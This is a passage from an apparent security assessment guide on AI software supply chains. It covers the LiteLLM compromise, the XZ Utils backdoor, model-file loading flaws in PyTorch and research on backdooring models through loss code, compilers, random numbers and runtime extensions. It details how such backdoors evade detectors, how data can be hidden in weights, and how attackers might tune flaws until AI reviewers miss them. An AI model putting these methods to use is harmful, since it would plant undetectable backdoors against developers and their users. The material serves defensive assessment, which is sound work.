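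The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, so any traces the disabled rules left in its logs did not lead the company to discover the attack in time. The container images stayed up until 14:20, almost an hour longer than the PyPI release, partly because it was early morning in California and the company had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

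Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, so a customer that waited until the next working day to replace its keys would have been too late to prevent this.

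As IT-Administrator notes, LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the malicious release, so a valid signature was no help to customers here.

Early articles, including those in Help Net Security and IT-Administrator, give a different explanation for the theft. They report what LiteLLM initially believed, which was that the tokens had leaked into the logs of an internal server and that the attacker had probably entered through a recently patched vulnerability. Wang's analysis replaced this explanation on 23 October, and LiteLLM left the earlier text online with a correction. An assessor relying on the first explanation would ask how quickly a supplier patches its servers, rather than whether it cancels exposed keys, as Wang's analysis suggests. That analysis is still the company's account of its own failure, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

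### What to ask an upstream project

An assessor can answer some questions about a project's build system by reading its instruction files, job records and past proposals, which requires no special permission. To run code on the project's machines, an assessor needs authorisation; Khan and Stawinski, for example, worked within bug bounty programmes. The project itself has to answer the remaining questions.

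| Question | Where the answer is | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Does outsiders' code run on machines that persist between jobs? | Usually public: instruction files name the type of machine, and job records may show the same machine again and again | The same machines also build releases |
| Do outsiders' jobs wait for approval? | Partly public: past proposals show what happened, but the setting itself is private | Approval only for first-time contributors |
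| What can the job tokens change? | Partly public: instruction files can set permissions, but the defaults are private | Write access for jobs that only run tests |
| Which secrets do the jobs use? | Names are often public; only the project knows what each secret opens and how old it is | Long-lived keys that can publish a release |
| Which outside tools run during a build? | Public if the instruction files are | Tools that can change version without review |
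| Who can switch off the rules, and where are those people's tokens? | Only the project | An owner's everyday account, or an owner's token inside another tool |
| Who can approve a release, and has this changed recently? | Only the project | Any two accounts, or a temporary exception with no end date |
| Who confirms that an exposed key no longer works? | Only the project | Nobody in particular |
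| Who gets an alert when someone disables a rule or deletes job records? | Only the project | Nobody, or only the account that made the change |

The public evidence has gaps. In 2023 PyTorch ran so many jobs that it reached GitHub's limit on records within a few days, so an assessor who looked a week later would have found the older records gone. Intruders also delete records, as both the PyTorch researchers and the LiteLLM attacker did. A project can work out what happened much more easily if it copies its logs to a system its GitHub owners can't edit.

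Some projects also keep their release process private. The signing instructions in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* identify the file that controls LiteLLM's releases, in a repository called project-releaser. According to IT-Administrator, that repository is private, so customers can learn which process signed a package but can't see what the process does. This makes the release process harder for attackers to study, but it also means customers have to trust what the supplier tells them about it.

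For the private questions, an assessor should ask for records as well as assurances. Useful records include a current export of the repository's rules, showing whether they also apply to owners, and a list of tokens with their permissions and the dates they were last replaced. It also helps to ask the project to show when each key exposed in one past leak stopped working. At LiteLLM, that request might well have uncovered the master key if made at any time between late May and October.

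A supplier's truthful answer about its release process can quickly go out of date. In mid-October, LiteLLM could have truthfully told a customer that every release needed approval from a single device in its office, but that would have been false a few days later. For an important supplier, the assessor should ask who can grant exceptions to the release rules, how long exceptions last, and whether the supplier tells customers about them.

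Upstream projects don't have to answer any of these questions. LiteLLM is a company with paying customers and a director of security, and PyTorch has a foundation behind it, so a large AI developer can reasonably expect a reply from either. A volunteer who maintains a small text-processing library may not have time to fill in a questionnaire, so the assessor may have only public evidence. The assessor should then record the questions that public evidence can't answer as unanswered, rather than count them as passed because the public files looked tidy.

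The assessor should ask the same questions about the client's own build system, because it installs these packages, often holds the company's cloud credentials, and may run the same outside tools. The assessor can at least insist on seeing that system's settings.

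## Judging the source code: infiltrated projects and planted flaws

In some attacks, the project itself accepts the harmful change, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential or break into a build machine. The takeover of event-stream was a small example. The best-documented large one is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. Training servers usually run Linux, so an AI developer probably has it on its machines. An inventory made with pip won't show it, because it comes with the operating system.

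### How a contributor became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby since 2009. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, the first of many. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) sorted Tan's contributions line by line and found that documentation and translation made up a larger share than program code. Such work attracts little scrutiny but makes a contributor look reliable. Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

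Collin was slow to deal with proposals, and in April 2022 people began to complain. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reproduces their emails. Someone called Jigar Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin denied losing interest, but described having a limited ability to care, mostly because of long-term mental health problems, and added that the project was an unpaid hobby. Someone called Dennis Ens then sympathized and suggested handing some of the work to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

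The complainers' email addresses have turned up nowhere else, not even in leaked collections of stolen data. Cox thinks someone probably invented these people to push Collin into giving Tan more control. This is a strong inference, but Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts.

By the end of 2022 Tan could put changes straight into the repository and, according to The Intercept (2024), didn't need anyone's approval. By March 2023 Tan was making releases. That month Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed data to open-source programs to find bugs, so that it sent its reports on XZ to Tan. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub and gained control of the site too.

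An assessor who read Tan's work in 2023 would have found little to object to. Of the 1,020 changes that Przymus and Durieux collected from the repository, eight were malicious, and all eight date from 2024. The warning sign visible before then was that one newcomer was taking over the releases, the bug reports and finally the website. But honest volunteers rescue struggling projects in the same way, so the pattern is little more than a reason to ask questions.

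### The repository and the released archive

Tan planted the backdoor in two pieces. On 23 February 2024, Tan added test files to the repository. Developers test a compression library on odd and damaged files, and a note written long before Tan arrived explained that many of the project's test files had no readable source. Tan's files contained hidden machine code, which did nothing on its own.

The next day Tan released version 5.6.0 as an archive for Linux distributions to build from. The archive included an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distribution built its package, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the compression library. Release archives normally contain generated scripts that the repository lacks, so one more did not look odd. Collin has confirmed that the altered script was never in the repository and that the test files are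 harmless without it.

Someone who read the whole public repository would therefore have missed the part that made the attack work. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but only to someone who also checked each of the legitimate differences. Even a reproducible build, in which independent parties compile the same source and get identical files, would have contained the backdoor if everyone had started from Tan's archive.

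The XZ Utils backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that most Linux servers use for remote logins. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. The modified version used a systemd library that loaded the XZ library, which OpenSSH does not otherwise use. The backdoor could have let the holder of one particular private key run commands on a server without logging in.

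### A slow login

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, describes how he discovered the attack. He noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He had also seen unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Tan had already tried to hide those errors with a false fix on 8 March 2024 and a revised backdoor the next day. Freund traced both symptoms to XZ, told Debian on 28 March and published the finding on 29 March, 29 months after Tan's first message.

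The backdoored versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora but few machines in ordinary use, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case where anyone exploited them. It was a near miss, and the discovery depended on Freund, an engineer who said he was not a security researcher. Deliberate testing might well have missed the backdoor. The script acted only during Debian or Red Hat-style package builds on one type of processor, so a tester who compiled the library by hand would have got a clean copy. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

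Collin then had to review nearly three years of changes before he released a clean version on 29 May 2024. In August 2025, the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made system images on Docker Hub, a public download site. An assessor should therefore check the images on which a client builds its training machines.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The patience and cost of the operation led some analysts to suspect a state, but the technical clues are weak. Alejandro Colomar (2024) studied the time zones recorded with Tan's changes, then withdrew part of the analysis. Some of the recent times that matched Eastern Europe apparently came from Collin's changes, which Tan reapplied with the original dates.

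### Repeating the attack on a framework

PyTorch would be harder to infiltrate than XZ Utils. Under its policy as of version 2.6.0, a contributor with Tan's standing could not add code alone, because the merge bot checks for approval from a reviewer listed for that part of the code. Release builds must also start from scratch, without files left over from test builds, even though this makes them slower. That makes it harder for one person to slip a script into a hand-made archive.

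A patient attacker could still build up two identities, one to propose changes and one to approve them. Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan probably used several names at once, so this would extend a method already in use.

Other features of PyTorch would help an infiltrator. A single release contains thousands of changes. Much of the code runs only on specialised hardware such as graphics chips, so fewer outsiders can test it. PyTorch also publishes its release dates months ahead, which would make it easy to plan an attack around them. Przymus and Durieux argue that Tan timed the backdoor to arrive shortly before major Linux releases, when the project was busy anyway. Freund noticed a half-second delay in logins, but a client could not count on noticing one in a training job that runs for weeks.

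A small package that the framework depends on is a more likely target than the framework itself. The project Tan infiltrated had one developer and about ten active people on its chat channel, and it provided a route into OpenSSH through systemd's library. An assessor can work through the inventory, starting with the small general-purpose libraries, and check how many people can publish each one, whether that number has changed in the past two years, and who made the last release.

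Removing dependencies also helps. On 29 February 2024, a month before the discovery, a developer proposed that systemd stop loading XZ's library by default, simply to slim systemd down. Cox believes the change would have defeated the attack, and cites speculation that the proposal forced the attacker to hurry. A client has to keep the packages PyTorch requires, but it can remove any others its engineers no longer use.

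### Flaws that pass for mistakes

Once Freund had found the XZ backdoor, it was clearly deliberate, because its machine code was hidden in test files. A subtler attacker would introduce an ordinary-looking vulnerability and exploit it later.

Tan's other work includes possible examples, such as a typo added to the project's build in late February 2024. The typo was in a short program that checks whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. It made the check always fail, so XZ ran without this protection but otherwise worked normally. The records list Collin as the person who committed the change, and he may simply have overlooked the typo. Most reviewers would have considered it a mistake if XZ had not also contained the backdoor.

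Tan had done something similar in 2021 in libarchive, another compression project. According to Evan Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, Tan submitted a change described as adding text to a warning, but it also replaced a safe printing function with an unsafe one. The project accepted the change without discussion and corrected it only after the XZ backdoor became public.

Even a thorough investigation may not establish whether a change was part of an attack. In June 2023 someone called Hans Jansen contributed code that chooses the fastest version of a calculation when the program starts. The change made the program slightly faster, and the backdoor later depended on it. Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version, and otherwise has no known presence online. But Cox allows that the change could have been an innocent optimisation, and Przymus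 and Durieux call its purpose unclear, even though the project is one of the most closely examined in open source.

A planted flaw can have exactly the same code as a programmer's mistake. The "hypocrite commits" study, in which researchers proposed deliberately flawed changes to Linux, relied on this ambiguity. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the code, such as a contributor's history or an explanation that turns out to be false, like Tan's account of the memory errors.

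A planted flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake is easier to deny, but the attacker can't control who uses it. Anyone who finds it can exploit it, whereas only the holder of the private key could use the XZ backdoor. A maintainer may also fix it by chance before the attacker gets any benefit. An assessor who finds a suspicious flaw should record what it allows, which machines have it and who introduced it. The assessor should treat the intent as unknown unless there is other evidence, and the client has to fix the flaw whether or not it was deliberate.

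### Model files that run code

The code that loads saved models would be a good place to plant such a flaw, because honest mistakes are common there. By default, PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a set of instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can import and call any function. Loading a stranger's file without restrictions therefore runs any code the stranger put in it.

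In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer Mikayla Gawarecki cites a ByteDance intern who attacked large training jobs, partly by inserting code into checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that such models were still turning up a year later.

PyTorch added a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, to limit what code a model file can run. Rebuilding a model's weights takes only a few functions, so this mode imports only functions on an approved list. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6.

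The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), published in April, reports Ji'an Zhou's discovery that a malicious file could run code even when PyTorch opened it in restricted mode. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, is rated critical and affects versions before 2.6.0. It mattered most to careful users, because PyTorch's documentation had presented the mode as safe and they may have opened files they would otherwise have refused.

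The cause seems to have been that the restrictions did not cover TorchScript files, which PyTorch can also load and which contain a model's program as well as its weights. According to Black Hat's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, a separate part of PyTorch processed these files, and restricted mode did not stop them from running code. The summary adds that some projects had pinned their PyTorch version, which left users exposed long after a patch was available.

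The problem continued after the repair. The memory flaw of January 2026, which Zhou also found, needed another correction in version 2.10.0, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* listed the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as still vulnerable. In March, *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026) reported a weakness in a newer file type, `.pt2`. If the safer way of loading such a file failed, PyTorch used unrestricted pickle without warning. The tracking site stack.watch noted at the time that an exploit was public and the project had not yet responded to a proposed fix.

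Nothing suggests that anyone planted these flaws, but a saboteur seeking access could add the same fallback code that a well-meaning engineer might add to keep old files working. Keras, a library often used with TensorFlow, has a comparable weakness. Smith and Ingram explain that Keras introduced a safe mode but still loads files from older versions with the older, vulnerable code, so an attacker only has to supply a file in the old format.

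An assessor can check how a client loads models without settling who wrote what:

- Search the client's code for `weights_only=False` and ask where those files come from. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a setting, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, that imposes restricted mode on every call to the standard loading function. A similarly named setting with `NO` in it turns restricted mode off wherever the code doesn't specify one.
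- Ask whether outside models arrive as safetensors, a more limited format that PyTorch considers the safest choice, and whether engineers open anything else on an isolated machine.
- Don't accept a scanner as the only protection. In December 2025 The Hacker News reported three critical flaws in Picklescan, a tool that searches model files for malicious code, each of which could let a harmful file through.

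### What the projects count as a vulnerability

Many of these dangers never get a public vulnerability entry because the projects do not regard them as flaws. PyTorch's policy states that models are programs and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. It does not count the issues it lists under secure use as vulnerabilities, and these cover untrusted models and inputs, private training data and unprotected traffic between training machines. TensorFlow's policy also treats models as programs, and it excludes problems that arise only when people use the software in ways it advises against.

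This position is defensible, since a language such as Python isn't faulty because it runs the programs people give it. For an assessor, it means that a client can have no known vulnerabilities and still be wide open to attack, for instance because anyone on the office network can send work to its training cluster.

PyTorch did offer restricted mode as protection, and it treated the mode's failures as vulnerabilities. Since October 2025, PyTorch has described the mode more cautiously in its documentation, warning that a file may still crash the program or corrupt memory, and that an object which loads safely may cause damage when other code uses it.

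Counts of published flaws need the same caution. For PyTorch, stack.watch lists one in 2022, none in 2023, four in 2024 and nine in 2025. The security company Corgea lists 45 for the same package, including one that its publisher has withdrawn. Stack.watch also files PyTorch under two names, so one of its pages shows no flaws in 2026 while the other shows the flaws from January and March. A rising count may equally mean that the code is getting worse or that more people are looking for flaws.

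As with PyTorch Lightning, a mismatch of names can cause automatic checks to miss a flaw. Engineers install the package as `torch`, but the January entry in OSV lists it as `pytorch`. A scanner that relied on that entry alone could report a vulnerable machine as clean. The assessor should compare the installed version directly with the corrected versions, which for these two loading flaws are 2.10.0 and later.

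### AI as reviewer and as contributor

No volunteer will read two million lines of framework code, but an AI model can review far more of it than a person can. The LiteLLM file that Claude confirmed as malicious in March 2026 was overtly harmful. A plausible fallback in a model loader is harder to judge, and an AI reviewer that finds one still can't tell from the code what the author intended.

A maintainer can use an AI model to find existing flaws and fix them, but an attacker who finds one first can exploit it without spending two years on translations and bug reports to gain the project's trust. An attacker who still prefers to plant a flaw can test it against the same models before submitting it, and revise it until none of them detects it.

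AI also makes the patient approach easier. Tan apparently used grammar checkers and translation software to find easy contributions, and Przymus and Durieux expect language models to do more of this work with less effort. One operator might then maintain a helpful presence in dozens of small projects. Przymus and Durieux propose that projects credit automated changes to the tool rather than the person who submitted them, so that nobody earns trust for a machine's work. That would help when changes are labelled as automated, but a contributor who submits a model's output under a human name would still get the credit. Projects would therefore do better to grant release rights on grounds other than the number of useful changes.

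## Recognising tampering that changes what models do

Most of the malicious packages described so far stole credentials and sent them to an outside server, but altered framework code can do harm without doing either. If the code only reads data, does arithmetic and changes a model's weights, as any training program does, a malware scanner has no familiar pattern to match and a network monitor has no unusual traffic to report.

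Attackers usually aim to give the model itself a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels or a particular name, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. The evidence may be in the model's weights, in the code that trained or ran the model, or only in the running system, where the code in memory can differ from the files on disk. Researchers have shown in the laboratory how to tamper with four parts of the computation, and an inspection that would expose one of these attacks can miss another.

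### The training loss

The loss measures the model's error on the current batch of examples. Training adjusts the model to reduce this number, so anyone who controls the loss can determine what the model learns.

Early research on backdoors assumed that the attacker could slip mislabelled examples into the training data, or could train the model and hand it over. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that even a company that collects its own data and trains its own models can end up with a backdoored model. Their attacker changes only the code that calculates the loss. The attacker knows the general task and the likely types of model, but never sees the data, the training run or the finished model, which is why they call the attack "blind".

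For each batch, the altered code calculates the ordinary loss. It also copies some of the examples, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and calculates a second, hidden loss. It then passes a weighted sum of the two to the rest of the training program, which works as usual:

> total loss = *a* × ordinary loss + *b* × hidden loss

The weights *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1. Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, and that an image classifier partway through training has an ordinary loss of 0.50. It has not learned the trigger yet, so it gives almost none of the altered copies the label the attacker wants, and the hidden loss is 6.00. The total is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 6.00 = 1.60. Three quarters of that comes from the hidden loss, so training can reduce the total fastest by teaching the model the trigger. Afterwards the hidden loss might be 0.05, which makes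 the total 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. The ordinary loss is still 0.50, and the model does its proper job as well as before.

The fixed values of *a* and *b* are only an illustration. The best balance depends on the data and the model, which a blind attacker can't see, so the real attack code calculates both values during training to find a mixture that serves both tasks. In a test on reading two-digit numbers, the backdoored model's accuracy on the ordinary task was 96.0% with this method and 94.5% with fixed, equal values. A model with no backdoor scored 95.8%.

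Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote the attack in PyTorch and tried it on several models:

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Ordinary accuracy, clean and tampered | Success of the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine pixels | Answers "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognising objects, adapted from an existing model | One pixel | Answers "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
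| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | Identifies any of four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood" | Answers "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

The film-review backdoor is the most troubling of these, because the attacker does not have to alter the input. Anyone who mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, triggers it. A similar backdoor could affect a model that screens job applications. The face-counting model identified people only 62% of the time, but its owner would have had no reason to suspect that it could identify anyone.

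The two researchers also tested three kinds of defence. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that makes a model give the same answer to any image, and SentiNet checks which part of an image the model relies on. Both could expose the basic backdoor, but they failed once the researchers added a third loss that penalised the signs each defence looks for. The model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when evading Neural Cleanse and by 0.3 when evading SentiNet. The third defence limits the influence of unusual examples during training. It works against an attacker who poisons 1% of the data, but it failed here because the hidden loss was part of every batch.

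The backdoor ends up in the model's weights, but tools that examine the finished model may miss it. The clearest evidence is in the source code, where a careful reviewer could see the second loss. Automatic tests were unlikely to help in 2020. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that three popular libraries built on PyTorch checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. Exact values are hard to test because results vary slightly between graphics chips.

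The attack can also be detected while it runs, because its extra calculations take time and memory. An attacker can reduce both by waiting until training is nearly finished, or by altering only a tenth of the batches. An assessor can ask whether the client records how long a standard training job takes and how much memory it uses, because without that record nobody could recognise the difference.

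Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a more direct check, in which an expert records the sequence of calculations in a clean training step and the client compares every later step with that record. The hidden loss adds calculations, so a tampered step would differ from the record. But this assumes the attacker controls only the loss code. PyTorch itself keeps track of the calculations, so an attacker who had altered more of PyTorch might be able to falsify the result.

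### Training code that leaks the data

Later researchers used the same kind of access to steal information through the model. An attacker doesn't need a network connection from the training machine, because the client eventually publishes the model or lets people query it.

In an early attack by Song and colleagues, altered training code made a model memorise artificial examples whose labels encoded the pixels of real training images. Each label can carry three bits if the model has eight possible answers. A rough copy of one small image took 1,960 artificial examples, so the attack could reveal only 25 to 50 images before the model's accuracy fell.

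The attack in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) reveals less information, but about far more records. Its code lets an attacker find out whether a given record was in the training data, which can be sensitive in itself, for example if all the data came from patients with one disease. The model memorises secret artificial examples that correspond to the real records. The attacker knows how to produce these examples, submits the one that matches a particular record, and judges from the model's answer whether the record was used.

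The first version identified about 52% of the training records when the researchers allowed one false alarm per thousand other records, and it damaged accuracy. They traced the problem to a mismatch between the real and artificial examples. The corrected version identified more than 99% on average and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The attacker has to change the model's structure as well as the loss, and must already have a copy of any record they want to check.

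Standard privacy audits missed the leak. An auditor normally queries the model with real records, and on those the tampered model looked about as private as a clean one. The difference showed up only on the secret examples. The model's weights hold the memorised information, but the tampering that caused the leak is in the training code, so a good audit result is no evidence that the code is clean. A code review might find the tampering, but Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted using outside code without inspecting it.

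### A malicious compiler

Before deploying a model, a company often runs it through a machine-learning compiler, which turns the model into fast instructions for a particular chip. PyTorch includes one, and TVM is a widely used alternative. By this stage training is over, and the company may already have tested and approved the model.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered the compiler TVM so that it added a backdoor to every model it compiled. They describe three ways an attacker could exploit this: distributing models that are already compiled, distributing a ready-made copy of the compiler, or offering an open-source compiler project useful new code, such as support for another chip, with the backdoor inside.

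The malicious compiler leaves the model's weights unchanged but adds a small detector to the compiled program, along with a switch that replaces the model's answer when the detector finds the trigger. In one demonstration, a content filter flagged a violent text as harmful but passed a similar text in which the word "and" appeared at chosen intervals. The researchers could also hide the trigger in invisible characters, or in an image by changing the colours of a 10-by-10 patch by a single step.

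The backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and did not affect accuracy otherwise. A tester would be very unlikely to set it off by chance. Even someone who knew the general scheme for the text trigger would have nearly five million possible spacings to try, and the chosen one does not occur in Wikipedia. The image trigger has 2^300 possibilities.

The training data, the training code and the weights are all clean in this attack, so inspecting them can't reveal it. Comparing the original and compiled models on ordinary inputs can't reveal it either, because their answers match. The evidence is in the compiler's code and in the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues examined one infected program with a reverse-engineering tool and found about 600 extra lines in a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of the added functions were a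 clue, but an attacker who supplied the finished program could remove them. The researchers concluded that someone who already knew the attack could find it, but that inspecting compiled models was not a workable defence in general.

They reason about most of the other defences rather than testing them. One of the more promising is to run the model twice, once with slight random noise added to the input. The noise might destroy the trigger, and the two answers would then disagree. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. If the malicious code arrived as a contribution to an open-source compiler, line-by-line review could catch it. Automatic code checkers probably would not, since the code has none of the memory errors they usually look for.

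### Honest compilers and crafted models

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies a different attack, in which nobody has tampered with the compiler. The attacker supplies a model whose backdoor does nothing until the victim compiles the model.

The attack relies on rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Compilers reorder and merge calculations to save time. In a first set of tests, these changes altered the outputs of ordinary models by less than about one part in a million, and none of the 100 inputs sampled for each model got a different answer.

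An attacker can build a model in which such a tiny change matters. Suppose, for illustration, that an input containing the attacker's trigger makes one of the early calculations give 1.0000004 in the original model and 1.0000006 after compilation. If the attacker has set a threshold at 1.0000005, the result passes it only in the compiled model. The attacker has trained the later layers to give the chosen answer whenever that happens, and has designed the trigger so that ordinary inputs stay below the threshold in both versions.

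Chen and colleagues tested six image models with three compilers, on CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, rated the models about the same as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked between 96.6% and 100% of the time. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models gave the same prediction in at least 99.9% of cases.

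The cause of the backdoor is in the weights, but the behaviour appears only in the compiled program. A scan of the downloaded model would therefore miss it, even if the client had verified every file of the framework. Testing the compiled program is better, but it has to be the one the client uses. In one experiment, a backdoor aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip worked 99.8% of the time there and no more often than chance in the five other combinations of compiler and chip. A laboratory that tested the model with a different compiler or chip could therefore find no backdoor and report that the model was clean.

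Further training weakened the backdoor without removing it. For three models, its success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for models without a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 31, they found patterns that made the compiled model's answer differ from the original's at least 80% of the time. The patterns are fairly large and nobody is known to have planted them, so they are stronger evidence that compilation can change a model's answers than that attackers can practically exploit popular models.

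For an assessor, the two compiler attacks differ mainly in whom the client has to trust. A company that trains its own models is exposed to a malicious compiler, but it is exposed to crafted models only if it also uses models from outside. Installing the compiler from a verified source helps against a malicious compiler but not against crafted models.

### Random numbers

Machine learning uses random numbers throughout. Training programs use them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and image generators start each picture from random noise. The numbers usually come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. An attacker who controls the formula or the seed can predict or choose the results.

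*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) found that frameworks follow no common policy on seeds, and that some code takes them from a fixed piece of text or the computer's clock. It surveys possible attacks, including keeping some types of example out of the training set and choosing initial weights that make a model learn badly. Differential privacy protects training data by adding random noise to the calculations, so an attacker who can predict the noise could weaken that protection.

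Even the order of the training data can create a backdoor. Clifford and colleagues compare their results with an earlier attack that only rearranged the examples. Its backdoor worked 45% of the time on average and 91% at best, with no loss of accuracy. Checking each training example would not have revealed the attack.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks diffusion models, a type of image generator, after they have been trained. A diffusion model removes noise step by step until a picture appears that fits the user's written prompt. With the most predictable settings, the initial noise and the prompt fully determine the picture. The attacker gets a malicious package onto the victim's machine, and the package replaces the function that supplies the noise with one that returns noise the attacker has chosen.

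The researchers tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, with 100 trials for each combination of model and settings. When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, the generator produced the expected picture every time, identical down to the pixel (a similarity score of 1.00). Untampered generators scored about 0.18, or 0.40 for the newest model. The attack also worked when the generator added more noise at later steps, because the attacker could fix the seed for that noise too. The built-in filter for indecent images let through 98% to 100% of the attacker's pictures.

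The attack was much weaker when the attacker did not know the prompt. Similarity scores were then 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for genuinely random noise. The attacker could influence the pictures but not choose them, so the paper's claim that the attack works independently of the prompt is too strong.

*DiffusionHijack* also describes the attack as inherently undetectable, but this is true only of certain inspections. The model file is identical to the official one, so checking its weights or checksum would not reveal the attack. PyTorch's own files may also be intact, because a different package can replace the function in memory when the program starts. The evidence is in that package and in the running program. An assessor could expose the version used in the experiments by requesting the same picture twice without setting a seed. The results should normally differ, but under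 this attack they would be identical. A more careful attacker might interfere only with particular prompts, in which case this test would fail.

As a defence, You et al. passed noise from a hardware device based on quantum physics straight to the generator, and similarity fell to its normal level. The defence worked because it bypassed the altered function. The researchers acknowledge that the operating system's source of randomness would also defeat fixed noise and fixed seeds. They didn't test an attacker who also tampers with the noise after it leaves the device.

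Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that finds the random functions in a library's source code and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. In their tests on PyTorch, it slowed programs moderately. A second version, which continuously runs statistical tests on the random numbers, slowed them significantly. These statistical tests check the numbers' overall distribution, which an attacker's fixed noise could match, so unexpected repetition may be a better sign of tampering.

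### Runtime extensions

The runtime is the software that carries out a model's calculations. Many runtimes accept extensions from other companies, because no single project can support every type of chip. These extensions often work directly on the model's data in memory to increase speed.

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, an engine for training and running models. An attacker might offer it on PyPI as a way to speed up training. ONNX Runtime's training system gives extensions unusually broad access, so the malicious one can read and change the gradients, the values used to adjust each weight, just before the training program applies them. PyTorch and NVIDIA's TensorRT give extensions less access, so the attack would need adapting.

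The attacks described so far follow a plan fixed in advance, but this extension can observe training and react to it. In the main experiment, it relies on an accomplice to get one image into the victim's training data. The image has the attacker's chosen label, a trigger and a faint pattern of noise that only the extension can recognise. When the extension finds the image, it removes the noise, repeats the image in 200 further batches and multiplies its effect on the weights by five, giving the image about a thousand times its normal influence on training.

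Without the extension, the trigger worked only 0.1% to 3.2% of the time with one poisoned image. With the extension, it worked 92.0% to 97.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and type of trigger. The paper's text gives a figure of more than 97%, but its results support that only for CIFAR-10, the simplest of the three datasets.

Two tools that search training data for poisoned examples found most of them when these made up 5% of the data, but missed the single poisoned image. Inspecting the finished model gave mixed results. The extension makes a backdoor stronger but not stealthier, so it does not hide a crude trigger such as a white square. When the researchers used a subtle image distortion as the trigger instead, Neural Cleanse and two other defences failed.

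The extension could also leak the client's training recipe, which includes settings such as the learning rate that can take weeks of computing time to choose. One method hid 14 bits in the model's weights by making tiny changes to 1,024 weights for each bit. An accomplice who downloaded the published model could read the settings, with no errors in 57 runs. The message survived both further training and the removal of half the weights. The other method trained the model to answer certain odd questions with code words, and nine questions were enough to recover the whole recipe. A firewall can't block either method without also blocking the client's product.

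Fourteen bits can only identify one combination from a list that the attackers agreed on beforehand, which is far less than stealing the model. Rahaman and colleagues probably also overstate the recipe's value, because they compare it with settings chosen at random. Those settings sometimes made a model worse than no training at all, and a competent rival would guess better ones.

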